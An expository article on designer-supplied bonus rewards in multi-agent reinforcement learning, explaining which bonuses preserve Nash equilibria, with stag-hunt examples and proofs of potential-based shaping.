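# Designer-supplied bonus rewards that leave Nash equilibria unchanged in multi-agent reinforcement learning

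## Markov games, independent learners and bonus rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. In many tasks, rewards come so rarely that learning is very slow. A common remedy is for a third party, the designer, to give the agents bonus rewards along the way, for example for getting closer to a goal or trying something new. The agents may then learn to collect the bonuses and neglect the task.

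When a designer adds a bonus reward to speed up a single agent's learning, the bonus should leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged. Several agents usually have no single best behaviour, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. A designer who wants faster learning on the same task therefore needs bonuses that leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Such bonuses exist, but many natural-looking ones change the set.

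### The game and its equilibria

The formal setting is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has n agents, a set of states and, for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ. At every step the agents see the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The game then moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). Both the transition and the reward depend on the whole joint action, but each agent controls only its own part of it. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, and one with a single state and a single step is a one-shot game.

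A policy πᵢ gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) with which agent i takes each action in each state. The joint policy π collects all of them, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone's policy except agent i's. What agent i tries to maximise is its expected discounted return,

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29.

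A best response is a policy πᵢ that gives agent i the highest return available against fixed policies π₋ᵢ of the others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, spells out why this notion is so convenient. Freeze the other agents, average their choices into the transition probabilities and rewards, and agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policies are exactly its best responses. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest:

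Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

The stag hunt is a small example that shows most of what can go wrong. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to a passage in Rousseau about deer hunters who are tempted to leave their posts when a hare runs past. Two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

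Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either would do better by switching. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. A hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability q earns 4q on average from stag and 3 from hare. These are equal at q = 3/4, so neither hunter can gain by changing, and each earns 3 on average.

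In games with several states, the inequality above concerns only play from the starting state s₀, so it doesn't constrain what an agent would do in states that the joint policy never reaches. For example, a firm may enter a market, and the incumbent may then fight (−1 for each) or share (1 for each). If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. "Stay out, and fight if anyone enters" is a Nash equilibrium, although the incumbent would do better to share if the firm entered. A Markov perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the inequality to hold from every state. Its policies also depend only on the current state. As Garrido-Merchán notes, Fink and Takahashi showed in 1964 that discounted games of this kind always have at least one such equilibrium.

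Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, state one of the central theorems on bonuses that leave equilibria unchanged. They call these equilibria "Nash equilibria", but they require the equilibrium inequality to hold at every state and let policies depend only on the current state, so the equilibria are Markov perfect.

### What an independent learner sees

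Nobody hands the agents the payoffs, so they have to learn them. The simplest way is independent learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as each agent running a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards while treating the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, for instance, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) of what each of its actions is worth in each state. After every step it moves the estimate a little, by a learning rate α:

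Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ].

This rule doesn't use the other agents' actions, so it takes little compute and scales easily, and it often works tolerably well in practice. But it assumes a stationary environment, and each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn.

Suppose one hunter's partner currently hunts stag nine times in ten. Stag is then worth 3.6 on average, and hare 3. If the partner, still learning, drifts to hunting stag half the time, stag is worth only 2. The first hunter's best action is now hare, although neither its policy nor the rules have changed, and its earlier experience favors the wrong choice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the game stay the same, so the convergence guarantees of single-agent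 algorithms no longer hold. Best responses are easy to define against opponents with fixed policies, but opponents' policies change during training.

Sparse rewards make learning harder still. In Lu and colleagues' soccer example, a player is rewarded or penalized only when someone scores, and must then work out which of a long sequence of actions was responsible. A player with teammates must also work out whose actions those were. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a test in which several rovers must observe the same point at the same time and the team gets feedback only when the episode ends.

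The chance of succeeding through random exploration also shrinks fast as agents are added. N agents with |A| actions each have |A|ᴺ joint actions per step (*Generative World Models of Tasks*, 2025), so three agents with five actions each have 125. If a goal needs one particular sequence of four joint actions, agents acting uniformly at random find it about once in 244 million attempts. Abboud and Gal (*ARMS*, 2026) consider sparse rewards a significantly bigger problem with many agents than with one, because the agents keep adapting to each other. By the time an agent has learned from a reward, the teammates who helped earn it may have changed their behavior.

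### The designer and the word "intrinsic"

The designer steps in by adding a bonus reward Fᵢ to agent i's environment reward, so that the agent learns from

Rᵢ′(s, a, s′) = Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + Fᵢ(s, a, s′).

The bonus leaves the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged. It may be negative and may differ between agents. The agents now play a second Markov game, with rewards Rᵢ + Fᵢ, and the designer hopes that the policies they learn in it also work well in the original game.

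Denser rewards may not be enough. *Generative World Models of Tasks* argues that rewarding soccer players for approaching the goal doesn't teach them to pass, create space or defend. This casts doubt on whether bonuses help, which is a separate question from whether they do harm.

Papers often call Fᵢ an "intrinsic" reward, which is confusing when a third party supplies it. In this literature, the word is best read as "not from the environment". It seems to come from work on curiosity, where a single agent gives itself a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited or predicts badly, and the environment's own reward is called "extrinsic". *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes how researchers extended these curiosity bonuses to teams. The name was later kept for bonuses that no agent generates for itself. In *LIGS*, for example,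 Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021) use a separate learning program to observe the agents and set their bonuses, which they still call intrinsic rewards.

### A bonus that destroys the better equilibrium

Suppose two novice hunters return from failed stag hunts with nothing, and a designer encourages them by adding a bonus of 2 for hunting hare. The table shows one hunter's payoff in this symmetric game.

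| This hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare, without the bonus | 3 | 3 |
| Hare, with the bonus | 5 | 5 |

Hunting hare now earns a reward of 5 whatever the partner does, and hunting stag never earns more than 4. Both hunters choosing stag is no longer an equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to hare. The randomised equilibrium is also gone, because no probability q makes 4q equal to 5. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to hunt hare.

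Two hunters who settle on hare earn 3 each without the bonuses, a quarter less than the 4 each that the stag pair earned before. The designer may not notice this loss, because the bonuses raise each hunter's total to 5 and a learning curve that includes them shows an improvement.

A smaller bonus also changes the set of equilibria, but less obviously. With a bonus of 0.5, the reward for hare is 3.5, and both the stag pair and the hare pair remain equilibria. But the hunters are now indifferent when 4q = 3.5, so the randomised equilibrium moves from q = 3/4 to q = 7/8. A hunter therefore needs to be surer that its partner will choose stag before doing so itself. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) reports the same pattern for a bonus computed from signals that every agent can observe. The pure equilibria, those without randomising, stayed the same, while the mixed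 ones shifted as the bonus grew.

Some designers want to choose the equilibrium. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies an outside party who changes a payoff matrix, at the lowest possible cost, so that a chosen combination of actions becomes the only equilibrium. The hare bonus accidentally does this for the hare pair. A designer who only wants to speed up learning needs bonuses that change what the agents experience without changing the equilibria.

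If a bonus leaves each agent's best responses unchanged, whatever policies the other agents follow, it also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, because in a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the others. Abboud and Gal base their guarantee on this implication. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a bonus can change a best response to policies that occur in no equilibrium and still leave the set of equilibria unchanged.

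### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Researchers mean different things when they claim "policy invariance" or say that a bonus reward does not change the solution. Lu and colleagues mean that the bonus preserves the set of Nash equilibria, while Mguni and colleagues mean that it preserves the team's optimal joint policy. Readers can easily mistake either claim for a guarantee that the agents will learn what they would have learned without the bonus.

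Equilibrium invariance is the claim that a game has exactly the same set of Nash equilibria with the bonuses as without them. The best-known bonuses with this property come from potential-based shaping and cancel out over an episode. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the single-agent results on these bonuses to many agents.

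The claim about a team's best joint policy applies to common-payoff games, where all agents receive the same reward and "best" therefore has one meaning. A bonus can preserve the best joint policy without preserving the Nash equilibria. In a team version of the stag hunt, each hunter receives 4 if they both hunt stag, 3 if they both hunt hare and 0 if they split up. If each hunter also gets a bonus of 3.5 whenever they split up, both hunting stag is still the best joint policy, at 4. But when both hunt hare, either hunter can now raise the reward from 3 to 3.5 by switching to stag, so the hare pair is no longer an equilibrium. Most designers would welcome this, but the bonus has still changed the game's set of equilibria.

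Neither guarantee determines what the agents learn. According to Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria of several learners unchanged and can also significantly improve the performance of the joint policy they learn. Both can be true because a game may have several equilibria, and bonuses change how the agents explore and therefore which equilibrium they find. Garrido-Merchán likewise cautions that this kind of shaping preserves the set of equilibria but does not determine which one the learners select. With one agent this would hardly matter, since all optimal policies earn the same return, but in the stag hunt the payoff is 4 in one equilibrium and 3 in the other.

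Conversely, a bonus can change a game's equilibria without changing what the learners learn. Two hunters who would have settled on hare without the bonus of 2 still settle on hare with it, even though the bonus removes two of the game's three equilibria.

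## Which payoff changes are harmless in a one-shot game

The bonus of 2 for hunting hare was harmful because each hunter could earn it by its own choice. A bonus that depends only on what the partner does, however large, gives the hunter no reason to prefer one action to another, because the hunter cannot affect it. So in a game with one state and one move, a bonus is harmless if the player who receives it cannot change its size by acting differently.

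### Bonuses an agent cannot influence

A bonus is harmless if, against any fixed play of the others, the agent that receives it cannot change its expected size. Fixed play includes the case where the others choose one particular combination of actions a₋ᵢ for certain. The bonus must then be the same whatever agent i does. Since this applies to every combination, the bonus can depend only on the others' actions:

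Fᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = bᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The function bᵢ can otherwise be anything. The bonus can even be random, as long as the agent's own action doesn't affect its probability distribution.

To see why such a bonus is harmless, take the gain that agent i makes by switching from aᵢ to aᵢ′ in the game with bonuses:

[Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + bᵢ(a₋ᵢ)] − [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + bᵢ(a₋ᵢ)] = Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The bonus cancels, so every gain from deviating is unchanged. This remains true after averaging over the other players' randomised choices, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

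The argument also covers looser kinds of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, which is often the most one can expect of agents that are still learning. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. For example, the two hunters could let a coin decide whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare. If the designer gives each hunter a bonus when its partner hunts hare, a hunter expects the bonus only when told to hunt hare. But a hunter doesn't choose its instruction, and disobeying doesn't change its partner's action, so the bonus doesn't affect what the hunter would gain by disobeying.

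*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), one of several works that call a payoff term of this kind "nonstrategic", shows that any finite game splits uniquely into a nonstrategic part and two other parts that determine all the incentives. The nonstrategic part is large. With three agents and five actions each, an agent's payoff table has 125 entries, one per joint action, and the designer can freely choose 25 bonuses for that agent, one for each combination of the other two agents' actions.

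### Positive affine transformations

Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number is also harmless. It multiplies every gain from deviating by that number, so positive gains stay positive and negative ones stay negative. Together with the nonstrategic term this gives the positive affine transformation:

Rᵢ′(a) = αᵢ Rᵢ(a) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ), with αᵢ > 0.

Each agent may have its own multiplier αᵢ. Multiplying an agent's reward by αᵢ is the same as adding a bonus of (αᵢ − 1)Rᵢ(a), which usually depends on the agent's own action. So although every bonus that passes the no-influence test is harmless, some harmless bonuses fail it. For example, paying each hunter a bonus equal to its catch leaves the equilibria unchanged.

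Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, prove that these transformations preserve Nash and correlated equilibria, including approximate ones if ε scales with the payoffs. If a designer multiplies the stag hunt's rewards by 0.01 but keeps a tolerance of 0.05, that tolerance corresponds to 5 in the original payoffs. No hunter can gain more than 3 in the original payoffs by switching, so every joint policy would count as an approximate equilibrium.

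Because these changes are harmless, Marris and colleagues can describe the equilibria of a game between two players with two actions each using two numbers instead of all eight payoffs, provided each player's own choice sometimes affects that player's payoff. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who chooses stag over hare gains 1 if the partner hunts stag and loses 3 if the partner hunts hare. Only the signs and the ratio of these two payoff differences affect the equilibria. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the hunter is indifferent when q × 1 = (1 − q) × 3, which gives q = 3/4.

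The multiplier must be the same whatever the other players do. Suppose the designer doubles a hunter's payoffs only when the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns the hunter 2 more than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and still earns 3 less if the partner hunts hare. Stag is still the best reply to stag, and hare to hare, so the pure equilibria survive. But the probability of the partner hunting stag at which the hunter is indifferent falls from 3/4 to 3/5. Marris and colleagues give a general formula for this shift, which divides the probability of each action by its multiplier and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here 3/4 and 1/4 become 3/8 and 2/8, which rescale to 3/5 and 2/5.

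### Why no other rule works in every game

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, asked whether any other transformations are as safe as these. The paper considers every rule that transforms each payoff separately, using a function for each agent and joint action that takes only the old payoff as input. These functions can be arbitrary, so one payoff might be exponentiated and the next reduced to its sign. Tewolde proved that such a rule preserves the set of Nash equilibria in every game only if it is a positive affine transformation.

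The proof begins with a game in which all payoffs equal the same number z. No agent can gain by switching actions, so every joint policy is an equilibrium and must remain one after the transformation. If the transformation turned z into a larger number for one of agent i's actions than for another while the other agents' actions stayed the same, agent i could gain by switching. The transformation of agent i's payoffs can therefore depend on the other agents' actions but not on its own.

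In a game where agent i has arbitrary payoffs and every other agent always gets 0, none of the others can gain by changing policy, before or after the transformation. A joint policy is therefore an equilibrium exactly when agent i is playing a best response. A rule that preserves the equilibria of all such games must also preserve agent i's best responses.

What is left is to show that preserving best responses forces the affine form. Let h and h′ be the functions that the rule applies to agent i's payoffs when another agent plays one or the other of two actions, and let that agent choose between the two with equal probability. Agent i's first action earns z in the first case and w′ in the second, while each of its other actions earns w and z′. The first action is a best response exactly when z + w′ ≥ w + z′, or

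z − w ≥ z′ − w′.

After the transformation, the condition becomes

h(z) − h(w) ≥ h′(z′) − h′(w′).

The two conditions must hold or fail together for any four numbers. Equal gaps between payoffs must therefore stay equal, and bigger gaps must stay bigger, wherever they lie on the scale and whatever the other agent does. An increasing function that keeps equal gaps equal is a straight line with a positive slope. h and h′ must have the same slope, which gives the single multiplier αᵢ, but their intercepts may differ, which gives the term cᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

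Cubing all payoffs shows what goes wrong otherwise. It preserves their order, and with it the pure equilibria. But the stag hunt's 4, 3 and 0 become 64, 27 and 0, so stag now gains 37 or loses 27, and the point of indifference drops from 3/4 to 27/64. (Bonuses learned from rankings, which a later section covers, raise this problem again.)

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can fix a table of bonuses in advance. The table adds Fᵢ(a) to player i's payoff, whatever that payoff is, so the slope is always 1. By the theorem, the table is safe in every game only if Fᵢ depends on the others' actions alone. The no-influence test is therefore necessary as well as sufficient in this case.

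### Changes that are harmless in one particular game

A designer who knows the game can safely use a wider range of bonuses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A bonus of 0.5 for cooperating fails the no-influence test, yet mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a bonus of the same size for hunting hare moved the randomised equilibrium.

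A payoff change can alter a player's best response and still preserve the equilibria. The published version of *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (Tewolde and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with an example from von Stengel. If one player's payoff for defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is lowered from 3 to 1, that player's best reply to cooperation becomes cooperation. But the other player still does best by defecting whatever the first player does, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

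They also describe a rule that preserves the equilibria of every game without being affine. It repeatedly searches for actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do, and replaces the payoffs of those actions with large negative numbers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule depends on the whole payoff table. It would even help the agents by steering them away from bad actions early. But the designer would first have to know all the payoffs, which the agents are trying to learn.

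In *Best Response Equivalence*, Morris and Ui (2003) define two games as best-response equivalent if every action of every player is a best response to the same beliefs in both games. A belief assigns a probability to each combination of the other players' actions. This condition is stronger than having the same Nash equilibria, but weaker than having the same payoffs up to an affine change. The following example, which Tewolde and Conitzer take from Liu, gives one player's payoffs before and after a change.

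| Player's action | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 |
| Second, before | 0 | 6 |
| Second, after | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

Let x be the probability that the other player plays left. Both before and after the change, the first action is best when x is at least 2/3, the second when x is at most 1/3, and the third in between. But no affine transformation turns the first table into the second. The gaps between the first and third actions are unchanged, which would require a multiplier of 1, while the gaps between the second and third have halved, which would require a multiplier of 1/2.

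Morris and Ui explain why this does no harm. Apart from games with certain coincidences in their payoffs, two games are best-response equivalent when the same pairs of actions can tie for best in both and, for each of these pairs, the payoff gaps in one game are a constant positive multiple of those in the other. The multiplier can differ between pairs. In the table, the first and third actions can tie for best, with a multiplier of 1, and so can the second and third, with a multiplier of 1/2. The first and second never tie for best. Before the change, they both earn 3 at x = 1/2, but the third earns 4.

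Payoff changes that are not positive affine can preserve all of a game's equilibria only if a player has at least three actions or an action that is never worth playing. The stag hunt meets neither condition, so only positive affine changes preserve its full set of equilibria. Its randomised equilibrium fixes the ratio between what a player gains by hunting stag when the other player does too and what they lose by hunting stag when the other hunts hare. Its pure equilibria fix the signs of these two payoff differences.

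Checking whether a particular game allows other harmless payoff changes can also take a lot of computation. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large games. Du showed in 2008 that deciding whether two two-player games have the same Nash equilibria is also co-NP-hard. Testing whether one game is a positive affine version of another only requires solving linear equations. Guarantees based on the bonus's form are therefore much easier to use than ones that depend on the details of the game.

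### The same equilibria with the ranking reversed

Harmless bonuses can be very large and can change the payoffs at each equilibrium. For example, a designer could give each hunter a bonus of 5 whenever the other hunts hare.

| This hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without the bonus | 4 | 0 |
| Hare, without the bonus | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, with the bonus | 4 | 5 |
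| Hare, with the bonus | 3 | 8 |

Stag still earns 1 more than hare if the partner hunts stag, and 3 less if the partner hunts hare, so all three equilibria remain, including the randomised one at q = 3/4. But the stag equilibrium, previously the best for both hunters, is now the worst. It gives each hunter 4, while the hare equilibrium now gives 8 and the randomised one gives 4.25, up from 3, because each hunter collects the bonus a quarter of the time.

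Equilibrium invariance concerns only what an agent can gain by changing its own behaviour. Going from the stag pair to the hare pair requires both hunters to switch, and the no-influence test does not limit what they gain by switching together. This bonus preserves the equilibria but changes the best joint policy, the reverse of what happened in the previous section's team example. Training both hunters to maximise the sum of their rewards would aim for the stag pair without the bonus, for a total of 8, and the hare pair with it, for a total of 16.

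The reversal also matters to anyone who predicts behaviour from payoffs. As *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* recounts, Harsanyi and Selten assumed in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone, if there is one. The hunters would then choose stag without the bonus and hare with it, although the bonus doesn't change any hunter's incentives. Harsanyi gave up this principle in 1995 because the fact that an equilibrium is better for everyone doesn't give an individual player a reason to choose it. A player who expects its partner to hunt hare should also hunt hare, even if both would do better hunting stag.

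The stag hunt example generalizes. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* proves that in any game with a pure equilibrium, nonstrategic terms can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of 3 to each player whenever the other defects is enough. Mutual defection then earns each player 4 and mutual cooperation earns each 2, while if only one defects, both get 3. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but it now looks like the best possible outcome even though the players behave no better than before.

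A designer might still want such a bonus, because it can make learning less noisy. Suppose the partner hunts stag nine times in ten. A hunter that chooses stag earns 4 or 0, with a variance of 1.44, while one that chooses hare always earns 3. With a bonus of 2 whenever the partner hunts hare, stag earns 4 or 2 and hare earns 3 or 5, each with a variance of 0.36. Stag's average advantage is 0.6 with or without the bonus, but the bonus reduces the sum of the two variances from 1.44 to 0.72. If the hunter tries both actions equally often and its partner's strategy doesn't change, it can measure the advantage just as precisely with half as many trials.

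A bonus of 2 for the partner's hare reduces the total variance the most, but any bonus above 1 makes a pair of hare hunters score higher than a pair of stag hunters. With a bonus of 2, each hunter earns 5 when both hunt hare and 4 when both hunt stag. The designer can avoid being misled by judging the trained hunters on the environment's rewards alone.

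## Bonuses that cancel out over an episode

Giving a hunter a bonus when its partner hunted hare did not change the equilibria of the stag hunt, because the hunter couldn't affect what its partner did. This reasoning fails when there are several states. An agent still can't affect what the others do in the current state, but its action helps determine the next state, where the others may act differently.

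### Steering towards the bonus

Suppose the first hunter leads the pair either to a forest or to a meadow. In the forest they play the stag hunt. The meadow has only hares, so both hunt hare there and get 3 each. They receive their rewards one step after the first hunter chooses the route, so with γ = 0.9 the meadow is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the first hunter. The forest is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if both hunt stag there. Going to the forest and hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium.

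Now the designer adds the bonus of 5 whenever the partner hunts hare. The incentives inside the forest stay the same, but going to the meadow now guarantees the bonus. The meadow is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, twice as much as hunting stag in the forest, so the first hunter leads the pair to the meadow and the stag equilibrium no longer exists. Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect.

States can also record past choices instead of places. Suppose the two hunt in the same forest every day, the state records yesterday's choices, and each hunter starts with stag and then copies what its partner did the day before. Without bonuses this is an equilibrium, because each hunter gets 4 a day, the most anyone can get, for a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. With the bonus, a hunter who switches to hare for good gets 3 on the first day. Its partner hunts hare from the second day on, and the hunter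 who switched then gets 8 a day, for a discounted total of 3 + 0.9 × 80 = 75.

The one-shot rule still works if no action affects the next state, because then an agent can change only what it earns in the current step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same condition to extend a different property of one-shot games to Markov games. But most tasks that need bonuses require agents to get from one state to another, so they don't meet this condition.

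Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number still leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, as long as the number is the same in every state. If the designer doubled the rewards only in the meadow, the meadow would be worth 5.4 and would again draw the hunters away from the forest.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Single agents can exploit poorly designed bonuses too. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on every lap. This can happen whenever an agent gets a bonus for approaching the goal but no matching penalty for moving away.

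Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its state potential, which is usually higher for states that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The γ is the agent's own discount factor, and states that end the episode have potential 0. (The next section covers what happens when these conditions fail.)

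Suppose an agent can go from start to end directly or through the middle. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(start) = 1, Φ(middle) = 4 and Φ(end) = 0.

| Path | Bonus for the first move | Bonus for the second move, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, middle, end | 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 − 4) = −3.6 | −1 |
| Start, end | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | none | −1 |

The detour gives the agent an immediate bonus of 2.6, but the agent loses all of it when it leaves the middle state. The bonuses on each path total −1, which is the negative of the start state's potential.

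The same happens on any path. After k steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵏΦ(sₖ) − γᵏ⁻¹Φ(sₖ₋₁)] = γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice with opposite signs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the arrival term of one step cancelling the departure term of the next. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the term γᵏΦ(sₖ) is zero. If the episode never ends, that term approaches zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains.

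A bonus can look exploitable when it isn't. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a potential equal to the negative distance to a goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still four steps from the goal gets a bonus of 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 at every step. If it stands there forever, its discounted bonuses add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets bonuses of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also add up to 4 after discounting. Standing still therefore earns no more in bonuses than walking, and the agent misses any reward the environment gives at the goal.

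### Two proofs for many agents

Two papers from 2011 extended the result to Markov games in different ways. Devlin and Kudenko apply the cancelling sum to an agent's whole history, a technique they take from Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov's 2008 paper on single agents. They show that, for any sequence of states, joint actions and rewards, the bonus changes agent i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀).

They describe each joint policy as producing one fixed sequence, which is true only if neither the policies nor the environment involve chance. But the difference is the same for every sequence, so it survives averaging over as many sequences as chance may produce. For every joint policy π,

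Vᵢ′(s₀; π) = Vᵢ(s₀; π) − Φᵢ(s₀),

where Vᵢ′ is the return with bonuses. The gain from any change of policy is then the same in both games, and so are the best responses and the Nash equilibria. The approximate equilibria stay the same too, without any change to the tolerance ε.

The no-influence test also applies to whole episodes. If we treat choosing a complete policy as a single action in a one-shot game, neither the agent nor the others can affect its total bonus. A potential-based bonus therefore subtracts the same amount from an agent's return in every equilibrium. Unlike the bonus of 5 for the partner's hare, it can't reverse the ranking of the equilibria. In a common-payoff game, it also preserves the best joint policy.

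In a one-shot game, though, a potential-based bonus is useless, because the only move leads from the start to the end and the bonus is −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever the agents do.

Lu and colleagues work state by state instead. They begin with an equilibrium of the original game and write down what each joint action a is worth to agent i in state s if everyone follows the equilibrium afterwards:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)],

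where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For a fixed state, these values form the payoff table of a one-shot game, and the agents' choices in that state are an equilibrium of it. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) lowers all of agent i's payoffs in the table by the same amount. That doesn't change the table's equilibria.

The proof must still show that the lowered tables belong to the game with bonuses. To do this, Lu and colleagues add and subtract γΦᵢ(s′) inside the brackets and rearrange:

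Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the reward with the bonus. The last is the next state's value, also lowered by that state's potential and then discounted. The lowered values therefore satisfy the equation that defines Q-values in the game with bonuses, so the original equilibrium is also an equilibrium of that game. The converse follows by the same argument, because adding a second bonus with potential −Φᵢ restores the original game.

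For example, a potential of 10 in the forest lowers each of a hunter's payoffs by 10. Hunting stag gives −6 instead of 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and −10 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Hunting hare gives −7 instead of 3 in both cases. Stag is still 1 better than hare if the partner hunts stag and 3 worse if it doesn't.

Devlin and Kudenko's argument is shorter and covers more. It applies to policies that depend on the past as well as the current state, and to Nash equilibria that restrict play only from the starting state. Because the sum cancels from any starting point, it also covers the Markov perfect equilibria that Lu and colleagues consider. Their own proof is more informative about what a learner encounters. Agents that learn Q-values choose by comparing actions within a state, and the bonus moves all the true values in a state by the same amount. (Devlin and Kudenko show that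 the bonus works like a different set of initial Q-values, which can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.)

### A separate potential for each agent

Both proofs use a potential that belongs to one agent. Agent i's bonus changes neither agent j's reward function nor the transition probabilities, so j's best responses stay the same whatever potential i has. The designer can therefore give every agent a different potential, or give bonuses to only some agents, since an agent without a bonus has a potential of 0 everywhere.

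The potentials can conflict. In a soccer game, one team's potential might rise as the ball moves up the field while the other team's falls. The designer could also give bonuses to only one side of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The rewards at each step would then no longer sum to zero, but the two returns would still sum to a constant, −Φ₁(s₀), so the sides would remain strict opponents.

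The guarantee holds for any potential, good or bad, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. For single agents, Ng, Harada and Russell recommended using the optimal value of each state as its potential. Lu and colleagues extend this to games by using each state's value in an equilibrium. Each action's long-term value then equals its immediate reward, including the bonus, so the agent doesn't need to look further ahead.

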